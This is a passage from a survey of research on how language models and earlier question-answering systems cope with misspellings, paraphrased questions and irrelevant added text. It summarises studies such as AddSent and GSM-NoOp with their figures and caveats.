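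They also located the first steps of the process by copying numbers from one run of the model into another. The model joined "po" and "or" into "poor", for example, but failed to join "err" and "or" into "error". For many such pairs, they copied the output of attention in the second layer from the successful run into the failed one. On average, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run's numbers and those of the successfully joined word.

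Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo" and "lder" compared with "fo" and "od". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention thus passes information about the earlier piece to the last one, where the feed-forward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the feed-forward network had these roles in all twelve models they tested, although some models needed up to ten layers to complete most of this process.

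Models can rebuild words from their individual letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers, and the models recovered fewer words. Blocking it from an early layer onwards also led to more wrong answers on question-answering benchmarks, while blocking it only in later layers did much less harm.

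These two 2026 studies used correctly spelled text, so the claim that models repair misspellings in the same way is an inference. The 66% recovery rate for misspelled words makes it plausible. But even if a model joined the pieces of a misspelled word perfectly, it would only get "develoment" and would still have to connect that with "development".

### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typing errors

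In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of a model that deal specifically with misspellings. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word being defined, in this case "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that the model had answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, turning "young" into "youneg", for example.

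They then measured the activity of individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward networks. They compared it with activity on the original definition and on a version that kept the correct spelling but had as many tokens as the misspelled one. If s is a neuron's average activity, its score is

Δ = s(misspelled) − max(s(original), s(split)).

The split version excludes neurons that merely respond to a word in several pieces. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons" and switched them off. These are the accuracies of three Gemma 2 models, in percent:

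| Model and text | No neurons off | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| 2B, misspelled | 86 | 87 | 73 |
| 9B, original | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| 9B, misspelled | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| 27B, original | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| 27B, misspelled | 95 | 94 | 91 |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones, but the drop was at least as large on the original definitions as on the misspelled ones. These neurons therefore matter for the task in general, and there is no sign that they specialise in correcting typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that correct an error from neurons that the error has disrupted.

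They applied a similar method to attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. The heads that reacted most to typing errors spread their attention more widely over the text, which suggests that the model uses context to work out the word. But in the two larger models, switching off these heads did less harm than switching off random ones, which is poor evidence that these heads repair the errors. With misspelled definitions, Gemma 2 27B scored 67% with these heads switched off and 33% with the same number of random heads switched off.

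Chan and colleagues compared how six perturbations affect the layers of GPT-2: random characters, keyboard errors, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. Random characters and keyboard errors changed the model's internal values most, but two features of the experiment exaggerate the difference. The researchers compared tokens by position, so one extra token misaligns all the later ones. The error rates also refer to different units. If 5% of letters are wrong, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵).

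Another of their measures, intrinsic dimension, does not depend on matching positions. It estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe the variation in a layer's numbers. At high error rates, keyboard errors lowered it in the early layers, while random tokens produced the largest increases. A typing error therefore seems to disturb GPT-2 differently from a random wrong token. The researchers also restored the original output of one attention head at a time to find out which heads help undo the damage. They did this only for random and shuffled tokens, so it remains unclear which heads, if any, help GPT-2 recover from a typing error.

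### Competing explanations for the improvement

None of these experiments explains why newer models handle misspellings so much better than the translation systems of 2017 did. One possible cause is that the newer models' training text contains misspellings, which would also explain why Zhao and colleagues found realistic typing errors less harmful than random ones.

Tolerance of misspellings develops during ordinary training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested OLMo-2-7B at successive stages of training on programming problems that contained typing errors or were split into tokens in unusual ways. In each layer, they subtracted the model's activations at the last token of the original problem from those at the last token of the altered version. The average difference shrank during training for both kinds of alteration in every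 layer except the last, where it grew. But a model learns many things during training, and the researchers did not vary the number of misspellings in the training text, so the study does not show whether those misspellings caused the change.

Models may also learn about spelling from clean text. Kaushal and Mahowald, cited by Zheng and colleagues, suggested in 2022 that models benefit from learning how tokens are spelled because related words often have no tokens in common. For instance, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". Learning which letters the tokens contain helps a model connect the two words, and could also help it with misspellings.

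Model size may also explain why some models are more robust than others. When Yang and colleagues split science questions into single letters, accuracy fell by 24.5 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 points for the one with 3 billion and 2.3 points for the one with 7 billion. In the experiment with definitions, larger models also kept more of their accuracy when the text contained typing errors. But Mistral-7B, which is about as large as the biggest of these Qwen models, lost 58.4 points on the split questions. Size can't explain that difference, or why NLLB was more robust than M2M.

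Newer models may also make better use of context, which probably helped the Japanese models cope with words replaced by homophones. Context seems less important for ordinary misspellings. Kaplan and colleagues normally gave Llama 2 the 100 tokens before each word, and recovery rates fell only slightly when they left these out.

Instruction tuning improves what models write after reading damaged text. When Zheng and colleagues split questions into single characters, models without this tuning produced replies such as "I aam glade tio hear", while tuned models wrote normally. The researchers think an untuned model continues the text in the style of its apparent mistakes, whereas a tuned model treats the reply as a separate turn. When they trained a small Llama model using a format that separated questions from replies, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words, compared with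 7% when the format did not separate them. However, the tuned and untuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were about equally good at repeating words that had been split into unusual pieces, so tuning may improve the writing without improving word recognition.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that separates these explanations for large language models. It would require training two models of the same size, one on text as people wrote it and the other on the same text with the misspellings corrected. If both models handled typing errors equally well, exposure to misspellings could not be the main cause. Repeating the training at several model sizes would measure the effect of scale, and testing the same misspelled words with and without a helpful sentence around them would measure the effect of context.

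## Paraphrased questions

Paraphrasing a question means asking for the same information in different words. Those words can all be spelled correctly, so a system that handles typing errors well may still fail on a paraphrase. Paraphrase tests reword the question but keep the surrounding instructions the same.

There are several ways to reword a question such as "Which city in America was the largest in 1800?"

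- Synonym replacement exchanges single words or phrases: "Which city in the United States was the largest in 1800?"
- Syntactic rewriting changes the structure and keeps most of the words: "In 1800, which was the largest city in America?"
- Free rewording can change both: "What American city had the most inhabitants in 1800?"

The last version specifies that "largest" refers to population, not area. Free rewording often adds or loses a detail like this, so it is harder to be sure the answer stays the same.

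### Small rules that change answers

Two years before CheckList, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for tiny rewordings that make a system fail repeatedly. Their method has six steps:

1. Translate each question into Portuguese and French and back into English to get a set of possible paraphrases.
2. Score how close each one is in meaning to the original and drop those with low scores.
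3. Put the rest to the system and keep any that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
4. Turn each change into search-and-replace rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the possible rules include "What" → "Which" and the narrower "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]".
5. Discard rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time, and choose a small set that causes many different mistakes. "What" → "Which" fails here because it produces "Which is he doing?"
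6. Ask a person to accept or reject each remaining rule.

The score in step 2 is

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

where P(x′|x) is the probability that the translation models turn x into x′ on the round trip. A sentence with many good paraphrases divides its probability among them, so the raw values are not comparable between sentences. Dividing by P(x|x), the probability of getting the original sentence back, reduces this problem.

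The researchers tried the method on BiDAF, an early neural system for SQuAD, and on a system that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. The last column shows how many of the system's correct answers became wrong:

| System | Rule | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | "What is" → "What's" | 2% |
| SQuAD | "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]" | 1% |
| SQuAD | "?" → "??" | 3% |
| Pictures | "Who is" → "Who's" | 3.3% |
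| Pictures | "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]" | 3.9% |
| Pictures | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |

These are shares of all correct answers, including answers to questions that a rule does not alter. The contraction's effect must therefore be larger than 2% among questions that contain "What is".

The picture system was weak with "which" because its training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how". The researchers suspect that the trouble with "colour" arose because the training data was mostly American.

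Twenty-six people with graduate-level training in the field also wrote their own rules. These reversed 3.0% of the picture system's correct answers, while the automatically generated rules they accepted reversed 14.2%. But on average they accepted only 8.7 of the 20 rules generated for the picture system. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?" Without the human check, many of the reported failures would not have been the system's fault.

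### Paraphrases with a chosen syntax

Round-trip translation tends to swap words but keep the sentence structure. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, built a system that rewrites a sentence to fit a structure chosen in advance.

For training they used more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair came from a Czech–English collection, and the other was a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, worked out the structure of each sentence as a tree. The top two levels of the tree serve as a template. For "She drove home", the template is

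S → NP VP,

a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network expands a template into a full tree, and another writes a sentence with that structure and the meaning of the input. Given a template that begins with a prepositional phrase, the system turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

Iyyer and colleagues tested classifiers on sentiment and on whether one sentence follows from another, but not on question answering. They generated paraphrases of each sentence from ten templates and filtered out the nonsensical ones. They called an example "broken" if the classifier was right about the original and wrong about at least one paraphrase. To check that the failures were fair, they asked crowd workers to label 100 of the misclassified paraphrases for each method and task:

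| Task | Paraphrase method | Examples broken (%) | Workers kept the original label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Chosen syntax | 41.8 | 77.1 |
| Sentiment | Round-trip translation | 20.2 | 68.1 |
| Does it follow? | Chosen syntax | 33.8 | 77.7 |
| Does it follow? | Round-trip translation | 20.4 | 81.0 |

Changing the structure clearly exposed more failures than changing words. The absolute numbers overstate the problem, because an example counts as broken after a single failure among up to ten paraphrases. The workers also disagreed with the original label in about a quarter of the supposed failures.

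### Gan and Ng's two test sets

In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) built two test sets of paraphrased SQuAD questions, one with ordinary rewordings and the other with rewordings meant to mislead models.

For the ordinary set, Gan and Ng trained a network on pairs of similar questions from WikiAnswers and Quora. The network rewrites a question to include a suggested word or phrase, drawn from a large database of phrases with similar meanings. Two people rated each of 3,000 paraphrases, and Gan and Ng kept only those that both considered equivalent to the original, with at most one per question, which left 1,062. In one example, "What was happening to subscriber numbers" became "What was going on with subscriber numbers", and a system changed its answer from "flattened" to "growth".

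They wrote the misleading set by hand. For each question, they looked in the passage for a wrong answer of the right type, such as another year, and reworded the question with words that stood near it. They found 56 suitable cases. These are the F1 scores:

| System | Ordinary set, original | Ordinary set, paraphrased | Misleading set, original | Misleading set, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
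| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

Ordinary paraphrases lowered each system's score by two to three points, and misleading ones lowered it by 26 to 43. On the misleading set, BERT gave exactly the right answer to 46 of the 56 original questions and 32 of the paraphrased ones, while BiDAF fell from 42 to 17. The set is small, but these drops are too large to be chance. Gan and Ng wrote both sets without using the systems, so the drops on the misleading set reflect a weakness that all three systems share.

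### The role of shared words

A weakness of systems tested on SQuAD was their reliance on matching words. The people who wrote SQuAD's questions could see the passage, so a question often repeats words from the sentence that contains its answer. A system can score well by finding the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question and returning a phrase of the right type from it.

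One of Gan and Ng's examples uses a passage about the television series *Doctor Who*. The passage includes the clause "826 Doctor Who instalments have been televised since 1963" and a later one about filming for HDTV starting with a special in 2009. The system correctly answered the original question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", which shares two words with the 1963 clause ("Doctor" and "Who") and two with the 2009 clause ("in" and "HDTV"). It answered "1963" to the paraphrase, "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", which shares five words with the 1963 clause and still only two with the 2009 clause.

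The same tendency makes a system ignore changes that matter. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2019) illustrates both problems with a passage about the largest city in America. Replacing "1790s" with "the nineties of the 18th century" and "America" with "U.S." in the question changes the system's answer from New York to Philadelphia, which appears in a sentence containing "U.S." When the question is about Canada, which the passage does not mention, the system still answers "New York". A test that uses only paraphrases would miss the second error.

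### Agreement between related answers

Two questions can have different answers and still constrain each other. A system that counts one bird in a picture should not go on to say that there are two. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, tested whether systems respect such connections. A program took questions and their correct answers and used grammatical rules to write further questions whose answers followed from them:

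| Relation | Original question and answer | Implied question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | What room is this? Bathroom | Is this a bathroom? Yes |
| Necessary condition | How many birds? 1 | Are there any birds? Yes |
| Mutual exclusion | How many birds? 1 | Are there 2 birds? No |
| Rearrangement (SQuAD) | When did Zhenjin die? 1285 | Who died in 1285? Zhenjin |

To check the implications, the researchers showed crowd workers the original question and answer without the picture or passage. The workers answered at least 95% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were correct. They could rarely answer unrelated questions about the same material, so the implied answers did follow from the original questions and answers.

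The score is the share of implied questions that a system gets right after answering the original question correctly. Three systems that answer questions about pictures averaged between 72.5% and 75.0%, and four SQuAD systems averaged between 70.9% and 72.9%. The paper calls this consistency, but the measure is stricter than checking whether a system gives the same answer to every paraphrase, because the implied answer must also be correct.

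Mutual exclusion was hardest for the picture systems. They scored between 42.3% and 50.4% on those questions, where guessing "yes" or "no" would give 50%. The worst result came from a system with a counting module. After counting n objects correctly, it denied that there were n + 1 only 22.4% of the time. Numbers occur in 12.3% of the answers in the training data but in only 0.3% of the questions, so the system had learned to produce numbers but had hardly any practice reading them.

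More accurate systems were not reliably more consistent. The SQuAD system with the highest F1 (81.5) scored 72.2% on implied questions, while BiDAF, with an F1 of 77.9, scored 72.1%.

### How consistency and accuracy come apart

Rewording questions can change many of a system's answers without changing its accuracy. If rewording turns a share L of all answers from right to wrong and a share G from wrong to right, accuracy changes by G − L, but the share of answers that switch is G + L. For example, if ten answers out of a hundred become wrong and ten others become right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the results have changed.

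A system can also be consistent because its answers don't depend on the question. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, compared accuracy and consistency for 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models they tended to be less consistent (−0.51).

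The researchers found this negative correlation puzzling, but their accuracy figures suggest an explanation. The six least accurate models all scored 22% on one benchmark, 25% on another, 23% on MMLU and 27% on a fourth. Six unrelated models would be unlikely to get identical scores by reasoning. They probably chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent but only about as accurate as random guessing.

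### Model-written paraphrases since 2025

Most recent studies use a language model to write the paraphrases, which makes it practical to reword thousands of questions. Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write five versions of each of almost 53,000 questions. On average, the models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, but their ranking hardly changed. The researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand.

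*Say It Another Way* (2025) found similarly small changes in overall scores. Its best model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, fell from 56.7% to between 54.3% and 55.5% on MMLU questions, depending on how the program paraphrased them.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked at questions without answer options. They tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematical problems. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters removed any that were too similar to the original or seemed to differ in meaning. People then checked about 1,250 of the pairs and judged 92–98% of them to be equivalent, depending on the dataset. These are results for GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic problems, in percent:

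| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all versions | Problems with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 62.7 | 58.3 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.9 | 80.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 93.2 | 87.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 94.2 | 88.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 89.2 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 15.1 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o solve 94% of the problems in their original wording, yet for about 15% of the problems, both solve some wordings and fail others. Faulty paraphrases may explain some of this inconsistency. All 13 models, weak and strong, lost three to six points on average, as one would expect if a few paraphrases had become unsolvable. If each problem had four paraphrases and 4% of all paraphrases were faulty, about 15% of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase. However, Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter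 check of the paraphrases did not change their conclusions.

Their figures for factual questions also need care because the scoring has three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. For Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all versions in 21.8% of cases on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But this model was right about 1% of the time with either measure, so nearly all of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1's results are more informative. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% on average, but its label varied on 29.7% of the questions.

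Larger models were generally more consistent, as *RoParQ* (2025) also reports for multiple-choice questions. In the Qwen 3 family, the result for the original GSM8K problem differed from the majority result in 17.7% of cases for the smallest model and 4.1% for the largest. Turning on Qwen 3's reasoning mode improved accuracy and consistency. In Lunardi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, asking models to reason step by step lowered consistency by about 7%. Most of those models were older, and many handled the instruction badly.

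It is hard to predict which wording will work. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had two small models write nine versions of each of 11,469 trivia questions. When asked whether they could answer a given version, the models were right only about half the time on questions from TriviaQA, one of the two source collections. A BERT classifier trained to make the same prediction was right about two thirds of the time. Some of the rewordings were less precise than the originals. When "At which city" became "At which geographical location" in a question about where the Blue and White Niles meet, a model gave the arguably acceptable answer "Sudan's confluence" instead of "Khartoum".

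*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to search for paraphrases that cause factual errors. The model was trained against a small Qwen model, but its paraphrases also misled larger models. Stronger models failed less often on any single paraphrase but still failed in the worst case. The study counts only questions that a model first answered correctly, so the score can only fall. Some of those first answers were presumably lucky, and almost any rewording would make them wrong.

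### Medical questions

Unstable answers are a particular concern in medicine, because two doctors may phrase the same question differently. *PSF-Med* (2026) contains 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases written by GPT-4. A second model kept only paraphrases that would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray, which is a much stricter requirement than having a similar meaning.

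*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 158 questions from this project to test MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. The model's answers flipped in 14.6% of cases between wordings as similar as "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" When the researchers trained it only to be consistent, it learned to give the same answer to every question.

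In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about tissue slides, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) used two wordings of each question. Most models were about equally accurate on both, but consistency varied between models. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters gave consistent answers 97.9% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did so only 43.4% of the time.

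Patients may also reveal what they hope or fear when they ask about a treatment. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Wallace, 2026) gave models the same expert-selected documents with positively and negatively framed questions. The framing influenced the models' conclusions, and this effect did not differ significantly between technical and plain language. The positive and negative questions are not strict paraphrases, because their framing suggests an answer.

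### Human-written paraphrases

People reword questions more freely than the early programs did. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked crowd workers to reword questions so that they misled the picture system but kept their meaning. The workers' versions differed from the originals by 18.1 characters on average, and the program's by 6.2. One worker changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?", a kind of rewording that round-trip translation seldom produces.

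The larger collections of human-written paraphrases are several years old. In 2019, Shah, Chen and colleagues gathered three paraphrases for each of 40,000 questions about pictures and found that the leading systems of the time were very sensitive to the rewording (*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*). *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues that used manually curated paraphrases. Annotators agreed on 95.5% of the paraphrases, but the models' predictions still varied widely.

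No large study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current models on questions that people reworded themselves. Lunardi and colleagues leave this to future work. Faghih and colleagues expect real users' wording to cause at least as much inconsistency as their filtered paraphrases. This is plausible but untested. The newest models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

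## Irrelevant text added to the input

Changing the text around a question can change a system's answer even when the question stays the same. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) left the question unchanged and added a similar sentence to the passage. Two years later, Gan and Ng's misleading paraphrases exploited the same weakness by giving the question more words in common with the wrong part of the passage.

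### How AddSent builds a distracting sentence

One SQuAD passage mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", a version of BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of the passage, BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

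Their method, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "38" became "37" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" became "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. Pick a false answer of the right type. The researchers defined 26 types of answer and prepared one false answer for each. For people, it was "Jeff Dean".
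3. Combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammatical rules.
4. Have crowd workers clean up the result. Five workers each edit the sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer.

The jersey number in the example probably came from a worker's edit, since the question is about age.

This leaves up to five approved sentences per question. AddSent tries all of them on the system and counts only the worst result. If p is the passage, q the question, a the correct answer and S the set of approved sentences, the score for one question is

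min over s in S of F1(f(p + s, q), a).

When Jia and Liang added irrelevant sentences that imitated the question, the average F1 of sixteen published systems over 1,000 questions fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The twelve systems they had not used while developing the method averaged about 38%, compared with 31% for the other four, but still lost about half of their original score. The most robust system fell from 78.5% to 46.6%. The irrelevant sentences in CheckList, which did not imitate the question, made a later BERT model fail in only 9.8% of cases.

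All sixteen systems are older than BERT, and critics later complained that papers went on citing the result as if it were current.

### The check with human readers

To test whether the added sentences also mislead people, Jia and Liang gave the passages and questions to crowd workers and took the majority answer of three. The workers' F1 was 92.6 on the original passages and 79.5 with AddSent.

Most of the drop in the workers' score has little to do with the added sentences. AddSent counts the worst of up to five attempts, so occasional mistakes lower the score much more than they would in a single attempt. When the workers missed an AddSent question that they had answered correctly before, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time. The four systems that Jia and Liang analysed did so in 96.6% of such cases.

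The AddOneSent variant avoids the problem by adding one approved sentence chosen at random, without querying the system. The workers then scored 89.2, 3.4 points below their original result, while the sixteen systems averaged 46.6, a loss of almost 29 points. Picking the worst sentence therefore accounts for about 10 of the 39 points that the systems lost with AddSent.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the passages that had misled BiDAF. They found seven small grammatical errors and only one sentence that contradicted the correct answer. That contradiction arose because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

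### Ungrammatical words

Two further variants add ten words that need not form a sentence. AddAny starts with random common words and changes them one at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the system's expected F1 most. AddCommon works the same way but does not draw on the question for its words. These are the F1 scores of the four systems on which the researchers ran every variant:

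| Added text | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

An ensemble combines several copies of a model, which made it more accurate on normal passages but hardly more robust to AddSent.

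AddAny's scores are very low because it searches for words that hurt one particular system. The words that cut the single BiDAF model's score to 4.8 left both versions of Match-LSTM at about 60. AddSent's sentences did nearly as much damage to systems other than the one they were chosen for, so they reveal a shared weakness.

### Overlooking a difference that matters

Jia and Liang distinguish between oversensitive and overstable systems. An oversensitive system changes its answer after a harmless paraphrase because it treats two texts with the same meaning as different. A system that AddSent misleads is overstable because it treats two texts with different meanings as the same, and so accepts a statement about Champ Bowl XXXIV as an answer to a question about Super Bowl XXXIII.

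AddSent tests whether a system gives the same answer after a sentence is added to the input. Systems fail this invariance test because they ignore the differences between the question and the added sentence, so training them to ignore small changes in wording could make the failure worse.

The BiDAF ensemble's results support this explanation. The question shared a four-word sequence with the original passage in 41.5% of the cases where the ensemble resisted the added sentence, and in 21.0% of the cases where it failed. The ensemble also did better on short questions, possibly because changing one word of a short question removes most of its resemblance to the added sentence, while a long question still shares many words with it.

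Overstability doesn't explain every failure, however. The words AddCommon inserts don't form a statement that a system could mistake for an answer, yet they lowered the average F1 of the four systems from 75.7 to 46.1. This drop looks more like oversensitivity to meaningless text.

### Irrelevant facts in school mathematics

Language models had a similar problem with arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. One problem gives Claire's age and says that Jessica is six years older. The added sentence says that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which doesn't change the answer that Jessica is 24.

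The researchers used templates to generate 58,052 problems with irrelevant text added, and checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the solution. They tested the models on a sample of 4,000. Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95.0% of the original problems when it worked step by step, but only 72.4% of the altered ones. GPT-3.5 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%.

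Codex solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. This is a strict standard, since the sample has about 40 versions of each problem and a single mistake counts as a failure.

Few readers would think the added sentences relevant. Some give the shoe size of a person the problem never mentions. Codex was more easily distracted when the sentence resembled the problem, solving 63.1% of problems with a sentence on the same topic and 80.7% with an off-topic one. Names related to those in the problem, such as "Jeanne's neighbor", also lowered its accuracy. The size of the number in the added sentence made less difference.

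A model might reasonably assume that a school problem contains only useful facts. Shi and colleagues therefore told Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information, but this raised its accuracy only to 77.8%. That assumption can't have been the main cause of Codex's errors unless it failed to follow the instruction.

### Clauses that seem relevant

The best-known test of this kind adds clauses that seem relevant to the calculation but shouldn't change the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They added an irrelevant clause to each problem in a second set, GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's 8-billion-parameter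 Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are the accuracies of six models, in percent:

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

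The often-quoted loss of 65 points is also Phi-3-mini's, measured from its score on the original GSM8K problems.

The extra length of the problems does not explain these losses. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses that did affect the answer, GPT-4o still solved 88.0% of the problems and o1-preview 94.0%, both higher than with one irrelevant remark added.

Whether a failure is the model's fault depends on the added clause. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so subtracting them is plainly wrong. Another problem lists today's prices and asks for Liam's bill at those prices, but a clause beginning "assuming that" adds that inflation has raised them and that everything cost 10% less a year ago. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. This answer is also wrong, but "assuming that" normally introduces information the solver should use.

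A third example, which is weaker evidence of failure, asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, the difference in the price paid. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well do the same, because the question has no other reason to mention the donation. So GSM-NoOp's scores probably mix real failures with reasonable readings of odd questions. A comparison with human solvers, like the one Jia and Liang made, would help to separate them.

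Mirzadeh and colleagues see the results as evidence that language models imitate solutions from their training data rather than reason. They point out that the main models they compared did not regain their accuracy when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the added clause, though the examples helped some weaker models.

### Length, numbers and meaning

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built their own version. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one that was plausible but did not affect the answer. They also wrote two kinds of harmless filler. One contained the same numbers as the distracting clause in a purely descriptive remark, and the other contained no numbers. The table shows how many points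 of accuracy each addition cost when the models worked step by step:

| Added text | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without numbers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filler with numbers | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Distracting clause | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Adding text did almost no harm by itself. Unused numbers did some, but most of the loss occurred because the added clause seemed relevant. This agrees with Cho and colleagues' experiment, in which an irrelevant sentence at the end of the input caused hardly more failures than leaving the input unchanged.

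The drop in accuracy depends heavily on how the test is built. Gemma-2-9B lost 30 points in this test but 57 in the original GSM-NoOp, where it fell from 79.1% to 22.3%. The two tests used different clauses and different prompts, so it is unclear which difference made the original harder.

Qu and Gomes also looked for where Llama goes wrong. They took problems that it solved with filler but failed with the distracting clause, and copied its internal values from the filler version into its run on the distracting version. Copying them before layer 22 of 80 almost completely restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had little effect. Other experiments suggested that the model chooses its arithmetic operations between these layers. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads in this range corrected 51% of the failed problems, compared with 19% for random heads elsewhere.

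In their view, the model solves problems in an orderly way, but the clause leads it to choose the wrong operations. This weakens the argument that failures on GSM-NoOp show an absence of reasoning. However, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that distractors in artificial school problems affected the accuracy of the calculations as well as the choice of steps.

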